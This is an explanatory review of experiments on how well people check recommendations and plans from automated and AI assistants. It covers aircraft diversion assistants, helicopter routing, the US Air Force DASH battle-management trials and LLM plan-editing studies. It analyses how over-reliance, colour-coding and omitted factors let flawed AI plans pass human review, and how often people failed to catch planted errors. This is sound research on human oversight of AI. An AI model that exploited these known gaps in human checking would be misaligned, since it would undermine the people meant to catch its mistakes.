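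That is a sensible way to divide limited time, but it could be dangerous if the estimates are wrong. An agent that, like the one on the Cheyenne flight, treated a weather forecast as certain could rate the gap between two storms as low-risk, and pilots who behaved as they did here would seldom check further.

The effect on acceptance is much less clear than the effects on trust and checking. Sadler and colleagues conclude that transparency increased agreement with the planner, but they found no statistically significant effect. Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the display and the risk. They accepted significantly fewer for the high-risk aircraft, although by the planner's calculations its recommendation was the least risky option and every rejection increased the risk.

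Sadler and colleagues planted no wrong recommendations, so their experiment cannot show whether less checking led to more misuse. The vehicle experiments, which included wrong recommendations, provide better evidence. In those experiments, fuller displays raised trust without significantly changing correct rejections.

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a planner whose priorities operators could adjust. In a medical emergency, for instance, the planner gave more weight to arrival time and nearby hospitals, and the operator could change those weights and ask again. The four dispatchers and two pilots who tested this version all preferred it and felt significantly more confident in the airports they chose, but these ratings do not show that they chose better airports. Adjustable weights could help an operator whose priorities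 differ from the planner's, but changing them would not correct a wrong forecast.

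## Aircraft diversion: 32 pilots and four versions of an assistant

A diversion is a landing somewhere other than the planned destination, for example because a passenger is seriously ill, an engine has failed or the destination has closed. NASA's landing planners proposed an airport once something had gone wrong, but airline pilots keep an alternative in mind throughout the flight. An agent that they consult only in an emergency therefore plays no part in most of their planning for a diversion.

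### Keeping a plan B ready

Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight experienced pilots about this work for *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023). Before departure, pilots choose an alternate airport, and they load extra fuel if they expect bad weather at the destination. In the air, they keep checking that the alternate is still usable. Niermann, who leads research on cockpit assistants at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), adds that the crew may not consider a better airport that comes within reach.

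Much of this preparation is meant to keep options open. On a Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The fuel ran out, and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway.

One of the pilots interviewed had to divert on the way to Hamburg. His planned alternate was Hanover, but he landed at an airport along the route instead. He reasoned that if half of Hamburg's traffic also went to Hanover, he might have to circle there until he had too little fuel to go anywhere else.

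The pilots' wishes for a decision aid were hard to reconcile. Seven of the eight said they would use one only if they could rely on it, and they did not want to have to work out during an emergency whether it was right. If he had to do that, one pilot said, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself." But six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would make their own decision first.

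Zhang and colleagues suggest that pilots want a tool they can fit into their own reasoning, and do not want judging the tool to be their main task. That is a sensible reading of the interviews. But if pilots are relied on to catch bad proposals, they have to make the kind of judgement that these pilots hoped to avoid.

The researchers had shown the pilots two mock-ups. One ranked airports and recommended the best. The other could run throughout the flight and only gave hints, pointing out facts that deserved attention. Five pilots preferred the ranking, largely because its screen was less cluttered, and two preferred the hints. Five said they would like a combination. The hints became the basis of what the researchers call continuous support.

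### Four versions of one assistant

For *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a working assistant and tested it with 32 pilots from four German airlines. Half of the pilots had diverted at most once in their careers, although their median experience was 2,500 flight hours.

Each pilot sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320 with the assistant on a tablet. In every version, the tablet had a map and a table of nearby airports, giving the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots used each version:

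- **Neither (the baseline).** The table appeared in an emergency, without any evaluation by the assistant.
- **Recommendations.** In an emergency, the assistant ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red cells marked criteria that an airport barely met or failed to meet.
- **Continuous support.** The table was available from the start, with yellow and red cells marking possible problems such as a wet runway. In an emergency the markings changed to suit it. For instance, a crosswind that is harmless on a normal flight may matter after an engine failure. The assistant never recommended an airport.
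- **Both.** The pilot had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order and thought aloud throughout. The researchers encouraged the pilots to consider whatever they would on a real flight, and told them that the assistant's evaluation was based only on the information in the table.

### How the assistant scored an airport

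The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers tuned by hand, without machine learning. Each airport received a subscore on each criterion, and its total was the weighted sum:

total score = (weight 1 × subscore 1) + (weight 2 × subscore 2) + …

The subscores were lopsided. Falling short of a requirement cost an airport more than exceeding it by the same amount gained.

In this invented example, the pilot wants to land with at least 45 minutes of fuel left and a crosswind of no more than 15 knots. An airport gains 1 point for every 10 minutes of fuel above the minimum and loses 3 for every 10 minutes below it. It gains 1 point for every 5 knots of crosswind below the limit and loses 3 for every 5 knots above it. Both criteria have a weight of 1.

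| | Fuel left | Crosswind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport X | 65 minutes (+2) | 20 knots (−3) | −1 |
| Airport Y | 55 minutes (+1) | 10 knots (+1) | +2 |

The assistant would recommend Y, although X leaves more fuel. Pilots could change the requirements and see how the ranking changed. With many criteria, it is hard to tell why an airport ranks first, even though each step is simple arithmetic.

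Any factor left out of the formula has, in effect, a weight of zero. Traffic was left out, so an airport would get the same score however busy it was.

### An engine failure and a heart attack

In the first emergency, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva on a flight to London. The researchers intended the assistant to be right, so that pilots would begin with some trust in it. It recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there.

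In the second scenario, a passenger on a flight from Tenerife to Munich had a suspected heart attack over the sea. The assistant recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers had consulted four other pilots while designing the scenarios, and those pilots said they would rather go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, so the researchers expected participants to resist the recommendation. Instead, 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally have preferred Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

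Seven of the eight baseline pilots also chose Casablanca, with no recommendation or markings to influence them, so the second result is not strong evidence that the assistant persuaded reluctant pilots. Experienced pilots who discussed the scenario had favoured a different answer from the one pilots chose in the simulator, which suggests that discussions may not reliably predict decisions.

### Hamburg closes

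The third emergency was based on a diversion the interviewed pilot had made. About an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land in Hamburg, a power cut closed the airport for at least several hours. The assistant's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights bound for Hamburg would also head for Hanover, which had filled up in the real event.

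The four consulted pilots raised the traffic problem without prompting when they discussed this scenario. They thought airports along the route, such as Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig, were sound choices. The researchers gave those airports slightly worse but workable weather to make Hanover more tempting.

The researchers counted a pilot as over-relying on the assistant if the pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic. They did not treat choosing Hanover as a mistake in itself, because most diversions have no single right answer. Any pilot who asked about traffic, or said they would ask air traffic control, learned that Hanover was running out of room. The table also shows why the other pilots chose different airports.

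| Pilots out of eight | Neither | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided Hanover for other reasons | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Besides the assistant, the airline's preferences were also an influence towards Hanover. Pilots who asked which airports the airline preferred were told it favoured Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. But the answer was the same for every group, and seven of the eight baseline pilots chose Berlin.

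The researchers had told the six pilots who followed the recommendation that the assistant considered only what was in the table. This general warning was evidently not enough to make most of them ask what was missing. The recommendations in the two earlier emergencies had seemed reasonable, which may have made the pilots less inclined to ask.

### How much can eight pilots per group show?

Six of eight pilots (75%) over-relied on recommendations, while one of eight (12.5%) over-relied on the plain table, so over-reliance was six times as common with recommendations (a relative risk of 6). Zhang and colleagues compared each version of the assistant with the baseline in this way.

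| Compared with neither | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 6 | 0.92 to 39.18 | 0.02 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 0.56 to 28.40 | 0.14 |
| Both | 3 | 0.39 to 23.07 | 0.28 |

The p-value and the interval in the first row seem to conflict because they come from different calculations. The p-value of 0.02 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the interval includes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

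The p-value comes from Fisher's exact test. Seven of the 16 pilots in the two groups over-relied. If the version made no difference, at least six of those seven would be in the recommendations group by chance about 2% of the time. The test is one-sided, so it counts only results in the direction the researchers expected. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the figure to about 4%.

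The interval, by contrast, covers both directions and relies on an approximation that is poor for such small numbers. It is very wide mostly because only one baseline pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic. If one more had done so, the relative risk would have dropped to 3 and the one-sided p-value would have risen to about 0.07.

Recommendations probably made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic, but these figures are too imprecise to show whether they made it twice as likely or 20 times as likely. The researchers also made three comparisons, and a common correction for this would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, which the p-value of 0.02 narrowly misses.

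The result also depends on how over-reliance is defined. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer. They did not mention traffic, so they avoided the trap without noticing it. Five of the eight pilots with the plain table gave traffic as a reason, compared with two of the eight with recommendations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the expected direction about once in six experiments.

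These comparisons with the baseline do not show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The result for recommendations was statistically significant and the result for continuous support was not, but neither result is a test of one against the other. In a direct comparison of six pilots with four, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about six times in ten. For recommendations alone against both together, six pilots with three, it would do so about three times in ten.

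Continuous support did not reduce over-reliance overall. Seven of the 16 pilots with continuous support chose Hanover without considering traffic, as did seven of the 16 without it. Adding it to the plain table raised the number of over-reliant pilots from one to four, while adding it to recommendations lowered the number from six to three. Continuous support may reduce over-reliance when pilots are given recommendations and increase it when they are not, but with groups this small, the differences may also be due to chance.

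### The pull of a red cell

The assistant's use of colour is a plausible reason why pilots with continuous support did worse than pilots with the plain table. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with braking action of "medium to good", which the assistant marked in red. Pilots with the plain table saw the same words without the colour, and either remarked that the runway was fine or said nothing.

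Many pilots who saw the red cells found them hard to ignore, even though they too considered the runway safe. One who had continuous support said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good." She looked more closely at Hanover as a result. Three of the eight pilots in her group searched for airports without markings during this emergency.

So the assistant still influenced pilots even without making a recommendation. When only one airport has no red cells, the colours effectively recommend it. Like the formula, they could not account for traffic, which the table left out. Colour-coding therefore needs as much testing as an explicit recommendation.

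If the threshold for a warning is strict enough to catch every possible concern, the assistant will also mark harmless facts, and a pilot has to override an instinctive reaction to each one. Seven pilots said the markings would be useful only if they made sense.

### Reasoning backward and forward

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to the direction in which pilots reasoned. In backward reasoning, the pilot starts with the recommended airport and looks for reasons against it. In forward reasoning, the pilot starts with the situation, works out what matters, and chooses an airport, which the recommendation may then support or contradict.

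European airlines commonly teach a forward method called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash is a reminder to pause before deciding. With a recommendation, the pilot sees a proposed decision before going through the first three steps.

In the Hamburg case, a pilot reasoning backward might check the weather, runway and fuel for Hanover, correctly find them all acceptable, and agree. A pilot reasoning forward might start from the closure of a large airport and ask where all the other aircraft will go. That question leads naturally to the traffic problem, which the first pilot could easily miss.

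The pilots' comments while deciding fit this account. When the engine failed, all eight pilots with recommendations looked first at the recommended airports, while six of the eight with continuous support came up with at least some options of their own. During the Hamburg closure, three of the eight pilots with recommendations ignored them. Two of those three thought of the traffic, and none of the other five did.

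That last comparison is suggestive, but it involves only eight people. Pilots who tend to think independently may both ignore recommendations and think of traffic, so ignoring the recommendations may not be what helped. Some pilots may also not have said all their reasoning aloud.

Continuous support was meant to encourage forward reasoning by helping pilots prepare. It worked best in the medical emergency, when five of the eight pilots who had continuous support without recommendations used a plan they had already made. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft kept flying, so they had to reassess the situation. Before the Hamburg closure, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. Those plans were of little use in the closure, because pilots had plenty of time and needed a suitable airport near the destination.

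This is a serious limit on the idea, because preparation helps most in the kind of emergency the pilot prepared for, and a planning agent is more likely to go wrong when something unusual happens.

### Why recommendations saved little time

The researchers timed each decision from when the pilot opened the assistant, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot named an airport. Compared with the plain table, recommendations shortened the average decision after the engine failure by 85 seconds, continuous support by 99 seconds and the two together by 119 seconds. The difference for recommendations alone fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

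In the medical emergency, recommendations alone did not clearly save time compared with the plain table. Pilots were in a hurry and mostly wanted to know whether the nearest airport was suitable. The plain table listed airports by flying time, so Casablanca was easy to find without a recommendation. Pilots who received a recommendation still had to check it, which took about as long as checking the nearest airport unaided.

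Pilots with both kinds of help were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster). Many had already chosen Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Six of the eight used it this way, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone.

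The measured time also excluded the time pilots spent preparing with continuous support. That is fair if the aim is to save time in an emergency, but part of the apparent saving comes from work the pilots did earlier.

Decision times after the Hamburg closure did not differ significantly between versions. Although pilots had time to compare airports carefully with every version, six of the eight who received recommendations were not looking for traffic and overlooked it.

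### "What has it taken into account?"

Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the assistant's figures covered. They asked, for example, whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping distance allowed for the failed equipment. Fewer asked how the assistant had reached its answer, which researchers who try to make AI explainable often assume people want to know. Three asked why it had made a particular recommendation, and four asked how it weighted the criteria.

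These questions are more relevant to the Hanover problem than a question about weights would be. A perfect explanation of the formula would have shown pilots, correctly, that Hanover scored well on fuel, weather and runway length. To find the flaw, they needed to notice that traffic was not among these factors.

A display could make this easier by listing likely omissions next to a recommendation. After an airport closure, for instance, it could show that the ranking does not consider how many other flights are diverting. But designers would have to foresee the omissions, as with specific prompts in the vehicle task. One of the pilots interviewed in 2023 doubted that any system could cover everything. If the landing gear will not come down, he said, a crew needs to know whether the fire service could lay a carpet of foam.

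Pilots could also test the assistant by editing its criteria. Some did this when it did not recommend the airport they favoured, relaxing requirements they thought unimportant. One pilot could not get his choice recommended whatever he changed, so he reconsidered it. Others succeeded and took the new recommendation as confirmation, but it was weak evidence because they had adjusted the assistant until it recommended the airport they wanted.

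Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which did not depend on recommendations and which even the baseline version provided. Similarly, the pilots in Sadler and colleagues' test of NASA's planner most often asked to go through fewer menus to reach the weather reports and charts they needed to evaluate a recommendation.

Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Several pilots suggested that the assistant should wait until the pilot had decided. One captain compared this to working with a first officer. If the captain names an airport first, the first officer tends to agree, and the crew loses the benefit of a second opinion.

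### Helicopter pilots and a route with a blind spot

A Delft experiment found a clearer difference between recommending a route to pilots and showing them their options. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) had eight helicopter pilots fly simulated routes around bad weather with three displays. One showed only a map with the weather and targets. Another added a suggested route. The third instead marked every safe turning point, with rings showing how much distance each would add.

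The software behind both kinds of help considered only routes with a single turn. On one course, the best route went through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns. On the other, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map but the software ignored it. Each pilot faced both situations with each display and made 16 decisions per display.

Pilots chose the best route in 14 of 16 cases with each of the plain map and the turning points, but in only six of 16 with a suggested route. The turning points had the same limitations as the suggestion, but pilots apparently had less trouble allowing for them. Because each pilot used all three displays, differences in skill between groups cannot explain the result. A poor choice could mean just a longer flight, so these figures do not count dangerous decisions.

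Pilots still preferred the display with the suggested route, particularly when it misled them. As in the Hamburg closure, neither kind of help led to better choices than plain information when the software had left something out.

### One route or several

In 1994, researchers on the flight-planning tool suggested that if a single proposal discourages comparison, offering several might encourage it. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024), by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, explored this idea with six airline pilots, who used a mock-up of an assistant for rerouting a flight from Marseille to Munich around bad weather. The pilots first told it whether to prioritise passenger comfort, the airline's profits or their own mental workload.

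The pilots tried three types of assistant. The first proposed three routes that served the pilot's first priority. The second proposed a single route when the threat was minor. The third proposed two routes. One spread any loss evenly over the pilot's other two priorities, and the other was chosen by weighing such losses against the gain on the first priority.

Pilots decided faster when the assistant offered one route than when it offered two or three. Hentati and colleagues suggest that pilots may have accepted the single route because it was offered, even if it was not the best for them. Pilots rated the version with three routes as the most useful.

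This is an observation about six people, and the researchers reported no statistical tests. The single route also appeared only for minor threats, where a quicker decision may be appropriate. Every proposed route was safe by design, so the study could not show whether more options help pilots reject a dangerous one.

The Hamburg closure gives some reason to doubt that a longer list of options would help. The assistant could already recommend up to three airports there, and Düsseldorf was on the list, but six of the eight pilots in the recommendations group chose Hanover. A longer list helps only if the options differ on the factor the assistant has overlooked and the pilot has a reason to compare them on that factor.

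### Tests in 2025 and 2026

DLR has since tested several assistants of this kind, mostly to learn whether pilots find them useful. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, 2025) reports on 14 pilots who tried an airport-ranking tool by video call. The pilots dealt with a jammed rudder and a hydraulic leak, neither of which required an immediate landing. The tool ranked airports by how closely they resembled an ideal airport and how much they differed from the worst one, weighting all criteria equally.

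Most of the tool's features got favourable ratings, but 13 of the 14 pilots said that its filter for airports used by the airline did not cover what an airline needs. They wanted it to consider things like maintenance, medical care and whether the airport had a spare runway. These pilots may have named missing factors readily because the researchers had asked them to review the tool. Most of the pilots who had recommendations during the Hamburg closure were trying to choose an airport, and did not spot the omission.

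Another DLR study, *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), tested whether explanations help pilots judge how far to trust an assistant. It compared two levels of explanation with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator. The assistant monitored the route throughout the flight and made recommendations, much like the version with both kinds of help in the Hamburg study. Pilots who received more explanation did not find the assistant significantly more trustworthy, but in their second session they felt better informed about how far to trust it.

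In a 2026 poster, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, Ternus similarly concludes that more transparency does not necessarily raise trust, but helps pilots assess whether their trust is appropriate. That would be better than simply raising trust, but a pilot can feel well informed and still miss a factor such as the traffic at Hanover, so the finding should be tested with some wrong recommendations. According to Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots in DLR's LOKI project wanted to know the system's limitations as well as its reasons.

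Only one of these tests put two pilots in the cockpit, as airlines do. In *DLR Project NICo* (González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), seven crews flew a full-motion A320 simulator in which the flaps jammed shortly after take-off. A tablet app ranked airports by distance, remaining fuel, stopping margin and crosswind. The crews liked the app and reported a very low workload, averaging 7 on a scale from 0 to 100. González Cabeza and colleagues infer that the app reduces workload, but no crew flew the scenario without it for comparison.

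The researchers gave the crews no bad ranking to catch, so the effect of a second pilot is still unknown. That pilot might ask how many other flights are heading for Hanover. But if both pilots start from the same ranking on their tablets, they may reason backward from it together, and each may take the other's agreement as an independent check.

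## Battle plans and everyday plans generated by current AI

The airport assistants ranked a short list of options by fixed criteria. Newer software can write whole plans with many steps, and can produce hundreds in the time a person needs to read one. The most prominent tests of such plans are the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in Las Vegas in 2025.

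### Plans in seconds

In each DASH experiment, software teams build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft, sensors and weapons from a command post. The tools propose "courses of action", the military term for plans. Most of the teams come from companies that the Air Force does not name. The table gives the main results from 2025.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Varied problems, from striking a target to refuelling aircraft | Choosing the best weapon system for a target | Complete plans, such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base |
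| People alone | Baseline for comparison | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software | Made decisions seven times as fast | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under one minute |
| Quality | Machine errors "on par" with human ones | Error rates similar to people's | Best tool 97% usable, people 48% |

The DASH 1 results come from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. The staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so practice may explain some of the gain.

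The speed-up in DASH 2 depends on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference per plan from the figures in the table, which come from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team.

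Claude's figures cover only the time spent generating plans. If a battle manager needed one minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole job would take just over ten minutes, and the advantage per plan would shrink from 400-fold to about five-fold. Any further gain would have to come from checking plans faster or checking fewer of them.

Some tools generated plans too fast for people to check them all. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The tools ranked their proposals, often with reasons, so a battle manager would probably look at the first few. In that case, the quality of the ranking matters more than the share of all the plans that would work.

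### Weapons that cannot see through cloud

Claude told reporters that some of the DASH 2 plans were not viable. For example, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Participants in the two-plan base defence task also had to catch such omissions, but a message had told them what the agent was missing. A battle manager would have to connect the weather with the weapon's sensor without such a message.

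Claude blamed the two-week development time and said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to confirm that plans were viable. But developers can sometimes do more than operators. A single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, while an operator would have had to catch the same fault each time it occurred.

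DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with participants from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people wrote.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but people often forgot or misremembered the details under pressure. The company with the best tool had also reworked all that material into a form its software could use.

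The 97% figure does not show that the developers had fixed the DASH 2 weather problem either. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team observed no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan that uses an infrared weapon on a cloudy day can fail even if every fact in it is true.

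### What the Air Force has not published

The Air Force itself judged the DASH 3 plans. It has not published the criteria, the number of plans, the results for the weaker tools, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, which an organisation choosing in advance might not pick.

The published percentages describe the plans the software proposed, but a safety case would need data on which plans people approved. The most important missing figures for human checking are how many unworkable plans the battle managers accepted and how many workable ones they rejected. Some of this evidence may exist, because the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2.

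An invented example shows why the two can differ. Suppose a tool writes 100 plans, of which 97 would work, and a battle manager catches half of the bad plans but also rejects 5% of the good ones. The check stops one or two bad plans and discards about five good ones. It is worthwhile only if approving a bad plan does more than about three times the harm of rejecting a good one. That may well be true of an airstrike, but the check helps much less than the phrase "a human makes the final decision" suggests.

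The DASH 3 participants may not have been good checkers, because someone who forgets a missile's limits while writing a plan may also forget them while reading one. But recognising a bad plan can be easier than writing a good one, so the 48% figure does not prove that they would have checked plans badly.

A sergeant in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he was not trained to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the tools because they could suggest options he would not have thought of, but those are probably the options he is least able to check. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours narrow uses of AI because, he argues, operators still have a good intuition for what the results should look like in those cases.

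First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the tools' plans as "about 80% solutions" and said they increased her trust. An 80% solution is a useful draft if the operator can find and repair the other 20%. A system that offers only "accept" and "reject" forces the operator to either keep the flaws or discard the whole plan.

### Three tools in a row

In May 2026, the Air Force linked several tools in a larger experiment called MASH. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one tool identified and categorised what was happening, another matched it with suitable aircraft, weapons or other capabilities, and a third generated courses of action. Each step could use a tool from a different company.

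Errors can start at more points in a chain of tools like this. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. An operator who looked only at the final plan might find it sensible and not notice that the target had been wrongly identified.

One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool they completed five or six. Ohlund said at the time that analysis of the data was still under way. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official release on the latest DASH experiment, again reports faster decisions but gives no figures for valid plans or for errors that operators caught. Ohlund wants future experiments to include problems with no perfect answer, which would make correct rejections harder to count.

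### Editing plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a non-military study of what happens when people can edit an AI-written plan. The 248 participants, recruited online, worked with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far weaker than current ones. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out in a simulation.

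The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone also said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome.

Three of the original plans were good and three had flaws. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into a single step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it would skip one of them. A participant had to split the step in two to repair the plan. The tutorial explained the limit of one action per step, but the plan would have looked fine to anyone who had forgotten it.

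In the table, the researchers rated quality from 1 to 5, and the range after editing covers the two groups that could edit. The last column is calculated from the group averages and covers the 127 people who could not edit.

| Task | Original quality | Quality after editing | Trusted the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 84% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3.0 | 2.9 | 84% |
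| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 94% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 96% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 85% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 81% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones. Treating trust as acceptance gives a sensitivity (d′) of about zero, meaning people could not tell good plans from flawed ones, and a bias (c) of about −1.1, meaning they leaned strongly towards accepting plans.

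That calculation is a little unfair to them, because a flawed plan could still succeed. The assistant carried out the credit card plan correctly 78% of the time without help, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because 84% of people trusted it and it never worked without editing.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible. They were clearly laid out and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." But everyone saw plans in the same tidy format, so the experiment cannot show how much of the misplaced trust came from the format.

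### When editing makes a plan worse

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality. Editing improved the currency plan a little, but even then only 10% to 13% of people completed both transactions. All three good plans got worse with editing. In the alarm task, correct outcomes fell from about 92% without editing to 78% with it.

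Participants deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times. Some found the plans too detailed, so they may have removed information that the assistant needed. An experiment with only "accept" and "reject" buttons cannot detect this kind of harm, because it occurs when a person edits a good plan into a bad one and then approves it.

Editing may do slightly more harm than the experiment measured, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. But participants earned only £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and no real money or flights were at stake, so people might edit their own bank transfers more carefully.

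Supervising each action helped more in the Japan task, where the plan was good but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 22% or 23% of the people who could correct its actions got the right result, but this was still higher than the 3% to 6% among those who could not. A concrete itinerary is easier to compare with a request than an abstract step such as "choose an itinerary".

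People who could edit or supervise also felt less confident and reported more mental effort. Less confidence in the flawed plans would have been useful, but their trust was no better matched to the plans' quality.

### Fourteen approvals and no known mistakes

*Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner for two robot arms that dismantle electric-car batteries. The user types a request, such as removing one battery cell, and the planner works out what else must come off first and in what order. A language model writes six candidate plans, and the same model then selects one that follows the rules. A simple program removes from the plan any object the cameras have not detected.

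In a study by Erdogan and colleagues, seven volunteers who had never controlled robots each typed two requests, one for each arm, then checked the resulting plans and pressed "Go". All 14 plans matched what the volunteers wanted. They rated their workload at 15 out of 100 on average and took an average of 198 seconds. An expert who planned by hand took 300 seconds, but the researchers give that figure only as context.

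The pilot shows that beginners can use the system comfortably, but it did not test whether they would catch a bad plan. The researchers planted none, so the record would be the same whether a volunteer read every line or pressed "Go" without looking.

In a separate test on 600 requests, the planner got the full sequence right 82.4% of the time. At that rate, it would on average get two or three of the 14 plans wrong, and it would have about a 7% chance of getting them all right. The volunteers may have been lucky or made easier requests. They may also have missed a mistake, because they judged the plans themselves.

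The low workload could therefore mean either that the automatic checks left people little to do or that people did little checking. The model that selects the plan may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it, and neither automatic check tests whether an arm can physically reach an object.

### Ten steps instead of two options

In the base defence task, rejecting a wrong plan meant selecting the right one, but rejecting an open-ended plan leaves the checker without a replacement. An open-ended plan can also go wrong at any step.

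Longer plans are harder to check, even when the reader judges each step equally well. A reader who accepts 95% of sound steps and 30% of faulty ones has a sensitivity of about 2.2 for each step. If this reader rejects a plan whenever any step looks wrong, they will accept a plan of ten sound steps only 60% of the time, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If one of the ten steps is faulty, they will accept the plan 19% of the time. Their sensitivity for the whole plan is therefore about 1.1.

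Some of those rejections would also be for the wrong reason. A reader may object to a sound step and change it, but leave the faulty one in place. It would help if the software could identify and mark the few steps that most need checking.

### Planting errors on purpose

Two papers from 2026 come closer to a direct test. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants looked for errors in a record of the agent's completed steps, not in a proposed plan. When given the usual wordy record, they missed small errors that had large effects.

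The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve, even though such a display seems a natural way to expose hidden assumptions, such as clear weather.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), thirteen people revised AI-written plans that could contain errors, and the researchers assigned the type of error at random. Each person worked on four questions with a new interface and four with a simpler one. The participants often used language models but trusted them little, and they reported a habit of verifying the answers, so they were probably more watchful than most users. The instruction to revise each plan also gave them a reason to look for faults. A battle manager with a ranked list and an "accept" button has no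 such instruction, so an experiment on approval would need to leave it out.
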